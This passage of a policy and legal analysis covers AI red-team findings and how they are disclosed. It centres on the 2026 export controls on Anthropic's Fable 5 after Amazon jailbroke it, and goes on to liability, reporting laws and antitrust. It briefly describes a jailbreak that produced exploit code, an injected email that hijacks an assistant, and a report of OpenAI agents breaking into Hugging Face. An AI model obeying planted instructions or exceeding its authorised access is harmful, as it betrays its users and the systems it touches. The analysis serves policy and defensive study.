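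The department removed the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and agreed to share more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised early access to models and safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat intelligence reports, and computing power for government testing. It also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order called for. These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was deciding when the company could sell its best product again.

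### Did a privately shared test result prompt the controls?

Amazon's report on Fable 5 very probably contributed to the government's shutdown of the model, though the public evidence doesn't establish that it was the deciding reason. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that calls from Amazon and at least five other companies led to the shutdown. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic writes that the government issued the directive after learning of Amazon's report.

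Kessler denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. A call could still have prompted that evaluation, or led officials to act on one they already had. Only a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, so there was little time for new testing.

Officials also had older reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had been alarmed to find that Mythos was to go to a South Korean telecommunications company it suspected of links to China. The dispute over military use of Claude had already damaged relations. Amazon's finding may have given parts of the government an occasion to do what they already wanted to do.

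There is no public evidence that a finding from CAISI's tests or the Frontier Model Forum's channel prompted the controls. Amazon did the testing itself, though it is disputed whether the government had asked it to. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that, according to Politico's source, officials had requested feedback on the model. It is unclear whether the Forum's published list of permitted uses would have stopped Amazon, because the list limits what a company may do with information from another member, and Amazon made this finding itself.

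Coordinated disclosure would have given Anthropic time to repair the weakness before others heard of it. Bessent heard of it only two days after Fable's public release, and Anthropic lost the product before outsiders could evaluate the finding that led to the loss.

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. This is fairly persuasive evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained were harmless. But one jailbreak doesn't show what else a determined attacker could get from a model that, by Anthropic's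 own account, was better at hacking than almost any human, and officials may have been more worried about that.

### The developer's dilemma

In the earlier invented example, an institute's testing was worth 4 to a leading developer and cost it 2. If a restriction on the product would cost 100, and sharing findings raises the probability of one by *q*, the developer's net gain becomes 2 − 100*q*, so it should refuse the testing once *q* exceeds 2%. Eighteen days without its best model could easily cost a company far more, relative to the value of a test, than in this example.

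But *q* is the difference that sharing makes, and staying silent is also risky. In June the government heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, so Anthropic would have gained nothing by keeping it secret. Officials might also punish a developer more severely for a flaw it had hidden. In that case *q* could be negative, and the developer should report quickly. The dilemma is worst for findings that nobody else is likely to make, such as those that depend on confidential documents or on seeing inside the safeguards. Developers also need expert testers most for these findings.

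CAISI's part in the affair shows both sides of this. When a member of Congress asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not say that CAISI had recommended the controls, but a developer could reasonably conclude that its tests may inform the next letter. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's director also joined the June talks on restoring access. CAISI's researchers then tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A tester that already knows a product can help its developer in a crisis by vouching for it.

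A developer that wants the help without the risk could still sign an agreement and share less under it. It might submit a model later or steer testers towards questions with safe answers, and outsiders would not see any of this.

A developer can't avoid the risk by declining to take part, either. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It could launch the model broadly only after officials approved in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a liberal advocacy group with a motive to criticise this administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Kessler came close to agreeing when he was asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had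 "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

The government could reduce the dilemma by publishing rules on how it will use test findings. The rules could specify how severe a finding must be before CAISI passes it to export officials, and how long the developer has to fix it unless harm is imminent. The government would be unwise to promise never to act on findings, since some should stop a release. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by law.

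### Other agencies and outside auditors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating the industry too. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed the investigation. It began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

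The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a red-team report could become evidence if a company had advertised its safeguards as stronger than its own tests showed. The FTC can also demand documents directly from a company. A promise of confidentiality from CAISI may stop it from handing over its copy of a report, but doesn't protect the developer's copy. No public evidence connects the FTC's investigation to anything that developers shared with government testers. A developer's lawyers would still have to consider that the FTC could obtain a list of known vulnerabilities before agreeing to write one. The 2015 Act restricts some regulatory uses of shared cybersecurity information, but how far that covers AI findings is a separate question.

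On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, with implementation dates in December. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

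An external auditor could ease the dilemma if it reported weaknesses to the company and gave officials only a general verdict. If it had to tell officials everything it found, companies would have the same reasons to be guarded with it as with CAISI. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

### Compulsory reports in California and the European Union

California and the EU require developers to report certain events. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

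| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes injury; large developers also send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures; under the Code, also a report on each model's risks and safeguards |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
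| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries from 2027 | Officials must protect trade secrets and security, and request only what they strictly need |
| Onward disclosure | To the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government | To authorities elsewhere, including outside the EU under confidentiality agreements |

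Neither law would have clearly required a report of Amazon's jailbreak. Nobody was hurt, no disaster occurred, and the model did not deceive its developer (deception can also trigger a report under SB 53). Most red-team findings fall outside the incident rules for the same reason. The Commission may still see some of them, because the EU requires developers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and the Commission can ask for the documents. The Code also expects a developer to update its report on a model if new evidence seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. A universal jailbreak might do that, but a narrow one probably would not.

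Both laws protect reports from the public and competitors much better than they protect a developer from the authorities. SB 53 has no general rule against using a report in enforcement, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California may also pass an incident report to the federal government, including the department that sent the June letter. It must first strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't need the developer's permission.

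The Commission can similarly use what it learns to enforce the AI Act. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A European developer therefore faces a similar dilemma. Unlike Anthropic in June, however, it can consult a text that sets out the powers, the grounds for using them and the duty of confidentiality before it decides what to volunteer.

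### Dependence on the companies

The opposite worry is that the government has too little power over the companies because it relies on them for information. Amazon told officials about the Fable jailbreak, and the fullest public evidence that it was minor came from Anthropic. Anthropic has since offered the government computing power, as well as staff to work alongside government evaluators. That should improve the tests, but an agency will find it harder to surprise a company if it runs the tests on that company's computers with help from its engineers.

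Companies also helped to write the rules. Lau and colleagues, citing The Information, note that the White House showed its draft framework to the leading developers for comment in July. Such consultation is normal, and officials need technical advice to design a sensible review. But the public and most smaller developers could not see the draft or the result, so they couldn't tell whether the leading companies had obtained terms that suited them. Fortune reports that smaller and open-source labs fear such frameworks could influence the structure of the whole market.

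Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said of UK AISI that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. The American government does have enforcement power, but it used that power within hours of first warning Anthropic and on evidence that outsiders could not examine. It can depend on companies for information and still shut down their products, which may be the worst combination for trust. Officials who can't get a full picture through routine reports are more likely to react abruptly to an alarming phone call.

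Compulsory reporting, with published limits on how governments use the reports, would partly address both problems. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and have said they will examine how AI companies disclose such incidents. The engineers who have to write the reports will care a great deal whether a new law also restricts what agencies may do with them.

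## Liability protection and the US cybersecurity sharing law of 2015

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) allows, but does not require, companies to share technical information about computer threats with each other and the government, and removes several of the legal risks of doing so. It also restricts what agencies may do with some of the information that companies give them. Congress passed the Act to address hacking and data theft, almost seven years before ChatGPT appeared, so an AI developer can rely on it only if a red-team finding fits definitions written for other purposes.

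### What the Act protects

The Act applies to two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) gives the current wording for both. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of several listed things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker, and the harm caused by an incident. A defensive measure is a technique or device that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability in an information system, such as a filter for malicious email. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems without their consent, so a company can't use the Act to justify hacking its attackers.

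A company may share either kind with another company or with the government, as long as the purpose is to protect an information system or the information in it. Before sending an indicator, the company must remove any details that it knows identify a particular person and that aren't directly related to the threat. This is easy for a red-team transcript, because the testers wrote the prompts. A real user's conversation needs more care, though the company could keep details that help others recognise an attacker. Recipients must respect any lawful limits the sender places on further use, so a list of permitted purposes like the Frontier Model Forum's is compatible with the Act.

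Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving this information in accordance with the Act. The other protections depend on who receives the information.

| Protection | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Shield against lawsuits over the sharing itself | Yes | Yes, but generally only through the Department of Homeland Security's system |
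| Exemption from public-records requests | Not needed, because private companies don't have to answer them | Yes |
| Legal privilege and trade secret protection survive | The Act makes no provision for this | Yes |
| Limits on regulatory use | None | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, but it may inform rules on cybersecurity |

The Act also lets companies exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law.

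These protections override other laws that might forbid the sharing. Brown (2026), a lawyer at Wiley Rein, writes in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that this override is critical because companies could otherwise face ruinous litigation under laws that never mention cybersecurity.

A developer that emails a vulnerability report to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, would probably not get the 2015 law's protection from lawsuits, even if the report counted as a cyber threat indicator. To be protected, the developer would have to send the report through the Department of Homeland Security, whose staff may know much less about the model than CAISI's do.

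The limit on regulatory use is also narrower than it appears. It covers a company's lawful activities, so it might not stop the FTC from pursuing a company that had deceived its customers. Agencies may also use shared information to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, including one from a weapon of mass destruction. The limit probably would not have helped Anthropic in June, since Amazon took the Fable 5 jailbreak directly to the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Department says it relied on its own evaluation.

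### Does a jailbreak threaten an information system?

The answer depends on how the Act defines a cybersecurity threat. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. A security control is a measure that protects against such an effort, and a security vulnerability is anything in hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat the control.

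Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password, logs in to an AI developer's servers and copies an unreleased model. The 2015 law clearly covers this theft, just as it would cover the theft of a customer database, because the thief had no authority to access the servers and breached the model's confidentiality. The developer could share the IP addresses the thief connected from, the fake login page that captured the password and a description of what was taken.

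The Act probably also covers a prompt that hijacks an agent. In the earlier example, the attacker who got an email assistant to hide a deadline had no right to alter anything in the inbox, and got around the assistant's training to ignore instructions planted in messages. That training looks like a security control because it protects the user's information. The Act also covers methods of making a legitimate user unwittingly help an attacker. That is close to what happens here, though a court would have to decide whether the "user" is the person or the assistant. The Act more clearly covers CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which could have given an attacker control of other computer systems.

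Some cases of hijacking are weaker. If planted text merely makes an assistant recommend one hotel over another, a lawyer would have to argue that a biased answer damages the integrity of the information the assistant processes. That argument is defensible, but few companies would want to be the first to test it in court.

A jailbreak that yields dangerous biological advice is much harder to fit into the Act. The user has a valid account and types a question, and the model answers it. Nobody has read or changed another person's data, the service keeps running, and the model is unchanged. The danger is to people who might catch a disease. Refusal training is a safeguard, but here it protects the public from the model's answer, whereas the Act's security controls protect a computer system and its information.

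A developer's lawyer could argue that a system loses its integrity when someone makes it do what its owner has forbidden, or that the dangerous knowledge is confidential information stored in the model. Both arguments stretch the meaning of the words, especially the second if the model learned the facts from public websites.

The U.S. Code also excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A person who jailbreaks a chatbot on an ordinary subscription has broken the terms of service but may have done nothing else that the Act recognises. The developer could argue that the person also defeated a technical safeguard, so the action involved more than a violation of the terms. The exclusion wouldn't apply to a business customer's contract, so the same prompt could be easier to share if it came from a business customer.

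However, many jailbreaks work on more than one subject. If a jailbreak also gets the model to write code for breaking into computers, using it is an action that "may result in" an attack on somebody's information system. The definition doesn't require the attacked system to be the model. On this reading, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have a reasonable claim to protection, and so would a universal jailbreak that the red team found while asking about biological viruses. The developer would be wise to test such a jailbreak on a cybersecurity question and record the result before sharing it.

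Even then, the Act covers only the information needed to describe or identify the threat. The prompt would qualify, but the model's answer about the virus probably would not. A finding of dangerous biological knowledge in a model would fall outside the Act if no safeguard had failed. The indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic for its nuclear classifier would most likely fall outside it too, because they describe a risk to the world rather than to a computer.

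### A jailbreak, a break-in and a lawsuit

This hypothetical case simplifies American law, which varies by state. Company A discovers that a jailbreak gets its model to help people break into computer networks. It shares the jailbreak with Company B on day 0, in a way that complies with the Act. On day 60, a criminal uses the same jailbreak on A's model to break into a hospital's network. A finishes its repair on day 90, and the hospital sues.

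If the hospital claims that A caused the harm by sharing the jailbreak, for instance because it leaked from B, the Act should defeat the claim. The Act requires recipients to protect what they receive against unauthorised access, so B might lose its own protection if it left the jailbreak on an open server.

The hospital has a better claim, because A knew about the weakness for 60 days and kept selling the model. The Act gives A no defence, because it protects sharing and receiving information, and the hospital is suing over A's continued sale of the model. A would have faced the same claim if it had told nobody about the weakness.

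A court would ask whether A behaved reasonably. One well-known test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose A could have switched off the affected coding features until the repair was ready, at a cost of $3 million. If the chance of a serious break-in during that time was 1% and the likely loss was $200 million, the expected loss was $2 million. That is less than the $3 million cost, so A could defend leaving the features on.

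Now suppose B replied on day 10 that it had seen criminals trying the same jailbreak, which raised the chance to 5%. The expected loss becomes $10 million, and leaving the features on looks negligent. The information A received through the channel has made its delay harder to defend, which is good for the hospital because it gives A a strong reason to act.

A could still win. It might show that it blocked the known versions of the prompt on day 2 and that a lasting fix couldn't have been ready before day 60. It could also argue that the criminal, or the hospital's own poor security, was the real cause of the harm. Courts have little experience applying these ideas to AI models, so neither side could be confident of the outcome.

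Sharing a finding affects the evidence available in a lawsuit more than it affects liability. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The day 0 message would be very useful to the hospital because it is dated, describes the weakness and may well include a severity score. The exemption from public-records requests doesn't protect the message from discovery, because it covers government files, not those of a party in a lawsuit. The hospital could also demand B's copy.

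Legal privilege would protect A's confidential request for advice from its lawyers, but it wouldn't protect the underlying facts, or an engineer's report simply because a lawyer had read it. A might lose the privilege if it sent its lawyers' analysis to B, since the Act preserves privilege only for material that goes to the federal government. A sensible company would send B the prompts and test results and keep the legal advice to itself.

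In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use an improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. This rule gives some protection to the repair on day 90 but none to the warning on day 0, although society has much the same interest in encouraging both.

B faces a similar problem. Suppose the jailbreak also works on B's model, B does nothing, and another hospital suffers a break-in. The Act does not create a duty to warn anyone or to act on information received, but it leaves in place any duty under ordinary negligence law, and B can no longer claim that it didn't know. A cautious lawyer might advise B not to join the channel, or to join and make sure somebody reads the messages promptly. The second is much better advice, because even if B stayed out, a court might decide that it should have found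 the weakness through its own testing.

The liability shield covers lawsuits over sharing information, which are the smaller part of a developer's legal risk. Such lawsuits are most likely to come from people whose data was shared, and a red-team finding usually contains nobody's data. A developer's lawyers will probably worry more about a written record showing that the company knew of the flaw.

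Congress could protect the record of a disclosure without shielding the company from liability for delaying repairs. It did something like this for hospitals in 2005. Reports that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation are generally confidential and unavailable to plaintiffs, but patients can still sue and use their original medical records. A similar law for AI could keep the message to B out of court while leaving A's own test logs available. This would remove the extra risk of telling someone else. It would also make some victims' cases harder to prove, so Congress could reasonably limit the protection to companies that start repairs by a fixed date.

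### Did legal protection produce sharing?

The best evidence comes from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a system the agency CISA set up in 2016. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, the agency designed it to exchange machine-readable indicators in real time. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) audits the agency's work under the Act every two years.

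DHS OIG (2020) found that the number of participants and the volume of indicators had both grown, but it recommended hiring more staff and improving the quality of the information. DHS OIG (2022) reported that the number of non-federal participants had risen by another 13% in 2019 and 2020, but that the agency had made only limited progress on quality.

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, according to the 2024 audit. The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. They also found that much of the fall in indicators was due to an important federal agency, which had stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns.

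The volume recovered from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But according to HSToday's *OIG*, a single private participant supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without that participant, the total would have been very roughly 1.1 to 1.7 million, not far above the previous year's. The number of users was 65% below its 2020 peak.

The Act's protections were essentially the same throughout these years, so they can't explain the collapse or the recovery. Recruitment, trust in the system's security and the decisions of one or two large contributors seem to have mattered much more. Companies may need legal protection before they will share anything, but it isn't enough to keep them sharing.

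AIS is only one channel, and companies may exchange their most useful information elsewhere. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a broader review by several departments' inspectors general, who judged sharing under the Act adequate. Brown credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI did work together on it, but it is hard to know whether they would have done so without the Act. Wiley Rein also advises companies that benefit from the Act.

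The Act's lapses provide another test. It expired when the government shut down on 1 October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The test is weak because the lapse was short and companies could hope that Congress would restore their protection retroactively, as it later did. Established partners also have contracts and habits that newcomers lack.

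Most AI developers are new to this kind of exchange, so the Act's protection might matter more to them than to Daniel's members. The AIS audits showed that one company was responsible for most of a tenfold rise in shared indicators, which had looked like a revival. A bare count of the findings shared through the Frontier Model Forum could be a similarly misleading measure of success.

### The AI playbook and the proposed sharing centre

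The agency CISA has tried to adapt its existing arrangements to AI. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook followed two exercises in 2024 in which officials and companies rehearsed their response to AI security incidents. It encourages developers and users of AI to report vulnerabilities and suspicious activity voluntarily, with checklists of what to include. It also explains how the agency will analyse and share the information it receives, and what protections the 2015 Act provides.

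A checklist could save time in an emergency, when a company's engineers and lawyers might otherwise argue over what to send. But like the Act, the playbook concentrates on threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems and the systems connected to them. A developer could use it for a stolen password or a hijacked agent, but it offers little help with a biological jailbreak.

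The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would spread information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies.

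Such a centre could reach organisations that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement excludes. A bank that builds an agent on someone else's model can respond to a new kind of hijacking by limiting what the agent can do, but only if it hears about the hijacking. A wider membership makes leaks more likely, so it would make sense for the centre to tell most members about the type of weakness and the recommended protection, and to give working prompts only to developers that can repair a model. CAISI might be useful for sorting the reports, since its staff have tested models from several developers.

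Another new body, Gold Eagle, depends more directly on the Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes it as a Treasury Department clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and patch software vulnerabilities quickly. It appears to be the clearinghouse that President Trump's June order called for. Industry associations wrote in July that, by the administration's account, Gold Eagle depends on the Act's protections and would be at risk without them. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but the dependence is plausible because ordinary software vulnerabilities easily fit the Act's definitions. Gold Eagle would help with flaws that an AI model finds in other software, which is different from repairing weaknesses in the model itself.

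### A law on short extensions

The Act will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It lapsed that autumn, and Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. It lapsed again briefly before President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February. The current extension is part of a temporary funding law that he signed on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The extensions have not changed the Act's definitions or protections.

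Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects mainly to the agency CISA's past work on disinformation, which is separate from the sharing of threat information that the Act protects. Paul will presumably lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

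The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a long-term renewal of the Act, but the Senate's does not, as Starks (2026) notes in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The bill normally passes every year, but some lawmakers fear that this one will fail because of disagreements over the war with Iran and military spending. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that negotiators are considering attaching the defence bill to the next temporary funding law. CBS News wrote in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* that another temporary funding law looked inevitable. That law could carry another short extension of the Act even if the defence bill fails. Lawmakers had reached no agreement by 1 December.

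A channel for sharing AI findings would ideally have contracts and procedures that last for years, which are hard to arrange under a law that Congress renews for a few months at a time. A lawyer drafting an agreement now would have to specify what happens to information that members share during a lapse. Congress has solved this problem before by renewing the law retroactively, but companies can't count on that when they decide whether to share a finding.

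The House version would extend the Act through 2035. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it would also define artificial intelligence, update the procedures for sharing and require the government to keep a system for exchanging indicators in real time. Roll Call reports that Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the existing text, to give Congress time to work out what AI companies need to share. He thinks there is a good argument that the present definitions cover much of what they need to share, but he wants Congress to add terms for attacks such as distillation. Distillation poses a difficulty similar to that of jailbreaks, since it may involve only ordinary questions sent in breach of a contract.

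Defining artificial intelligence won't settle whether the Act covers a jailbreak that endangers people without endangering a computer. Congress would have to extend the definition of a threat to include harmful uses of a model's answers. It would also have to decide who should receive the reports, because a system built to circulate suspicious internet addresses to hundreds of organisations would be poorly suited to sharing a working jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons.

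## Antitrust law and the 2026 proposal to protect AI security collaboration

The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption doesn't cover jailbreaks that fall outside the Act. A company can still send such a jailbreak to a rival, but its lawyers have to be satisfied that ordinary antitrust law allows it. That law is fairly lenient on technical warnings and very strict on agreements to sell less or to sell later. In 2026, American officials and AI companies often discussed both warnings and sales agreements as safety coordination, which sometimes made their disagreements seem larger than they were.

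### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that delays its own model for its own reasons does not break section 1, even if its rivals then choose to do the same.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the two main standards that courts apply. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal per se, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by showing that they meant well or did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to competition.

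Safety doesn't automatically count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason doesn't let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from excusing lost competition because of safety gains.

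A company that shares a jailbreak with a rival doesn't have to argue that public safety justifies reducing competition, because the rival's product improves and the two companies compete as hard as before. Companies that agree to delay their model releases do have to argue this, because any protection the agreement gives the public comes from reducing competition.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC can both bring civil cases, and the DOJ can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and a private plaintiff who wins generally receives three times its losses. To use invented numbers, suppose that sharing a finding is worth $1 million to a company but creates a 1 in 200 chance that it will lose a private lawsuit over $100 million in losses. Tripled damages would be $300 million, so the expected damages are $1.5 million. A cautious company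 would keep the finding to itself, even though sharing it would almost certainly not have led to damages.

### Five acts, from safest to riskiest

The ratings in this table are estimates, because there is very little case law on cooperation between AI developers.

| What a member of a sharing group does | Standard a court would probably apply | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a rival a jailbreak | Rule of reason | Low |
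| Shares a safeguard's design | Rule of reason | Low, but higher if the companies agree to use only that design |
| Joins other members in refusing a start-up entry | Rule of reason, or per se if the start-up can't compete without access | Moderate |
| Tells a rival its unannounced release date | Rule of reason, unless it is part of an agreement on timing | Considerable |
| Agrees with a rival to delay release | Quite possibly per se | High |

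A jailbreak is a technical fact about how a model fails, and knowing it doesn't help anyone set prices. The message sent with it needs more care. If an engineer adds that the jailbreak also works on an unannounced model launching in March at half the current price, the company has also disclosed its business plans.

Sharing a safeguard's design is a form of joint research, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. A plaintiff could object that companies that share their safeguards will spend less on inventing new ones. Gordon and colleagues' model predicts lower spending, but in its simplest version each firm ends up equally secure at lower cost, which would be a good defence. The companies would have a weaker case if they agreed not to offer anything better than the shared design, because customers choose between models partly on security.

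Sharing a release date is riskier because a defender rarely needs it. A rival that knows it has four months before a competing launch can postpone its own model or keep its prices up. A company that needs a weakness fixed before launch can ask for the repair by a certain date without mentioning the launch. Announcing the release date publicly is also much safer than sharing it privately, since customers then learn it too.

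### Refusing a rival entry

When competitors jointly refuse to deal with another company, a court may treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. But in a 1985 case about a buying cooperative that had expelled an office-supply shop, the Supreme Court held that such an expulsion isn't illegal per se unless the group has market power or exclusive access to something a rival needs to compete.

A sharing group could therefore turn away a start-up that can't keep a working jailbreak secret. It would face much greater legal risk if its real reason was that the start-up's model was cheap. Written admission rules, applied to everyone, would make it easier to prove the real reason for a rejection. The group could also reduce the harm of excluding an applicant by still sending it warnings about its own model.

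In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, Singh makes the exclusion argument against Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly and instead gave access to a consortium of more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The companies were to share what they learned and to use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software.

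Singh is concerned that members get a head start over their competitors. Google, for example, could use Mythos to secure its browser before a smaller browser company had access to anything comparable. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, was a member, while many of its smaller competitors were not. Singh also found the choice of members hard to explain, since Meta and Oracle were missing and Anthropic hadn't made its criteria clear.

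The antitrust argument is weakest on whether the members agreed on whom to exclude. A company can normally decide who gets its product, so if Anthropic alone chose the partners, they didn't form a cartel by accepting. Singh describes the exclusion as collective, but the public facts fit a decision by Anthropic alone just as well. There was also a real security reason to limit access, because anyone with the model could have used it to find vulnerabilities to attack.

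The antitrust concern about information sharing within the consortium is harder to dismiss. Forty companies that compete in many markets were exchanging technical data and best practices, with no outsider checking what else they discussed. Singh suggests the companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter could set limits on what the members exchange and how long the exclusivity lasts.

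The same objection could apply to the Frontier Model Forum, although its channel concerns flaws in the models themselves, while Glasswing concerns flaws in other companies' software. If all six members have blocked an attack and a start-up has never heard of it, customers have another reason to buy from a member.

### Detecting distillation and countering it

Distillation, in which a company trains a copy of an AI model on the original's answers, is the main reason antitrust law has entered the debate over sharing. To collect enough answers, the company opens many accounts and sends a large number of prompts. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office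 of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cites public reports of Chinese actors using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions.

Comparing records helps because the copying may look innocent to each developer separately. Suppose three developers each investigate any network that sends more than 1,000 suspicious prompts a day. A copier that sends 900 to each stays below every limit, but together the developers can see 2,700. They can compare prompts without showing them to each other by exchanging hashes, short fingerprints that match if two prompts are identical but don't directly reveal the text.

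Accounts of how far the companies have worked together against distillation appear to conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Meserole later testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Schnabel and Crane, who have drafted a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, quote his testimony in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

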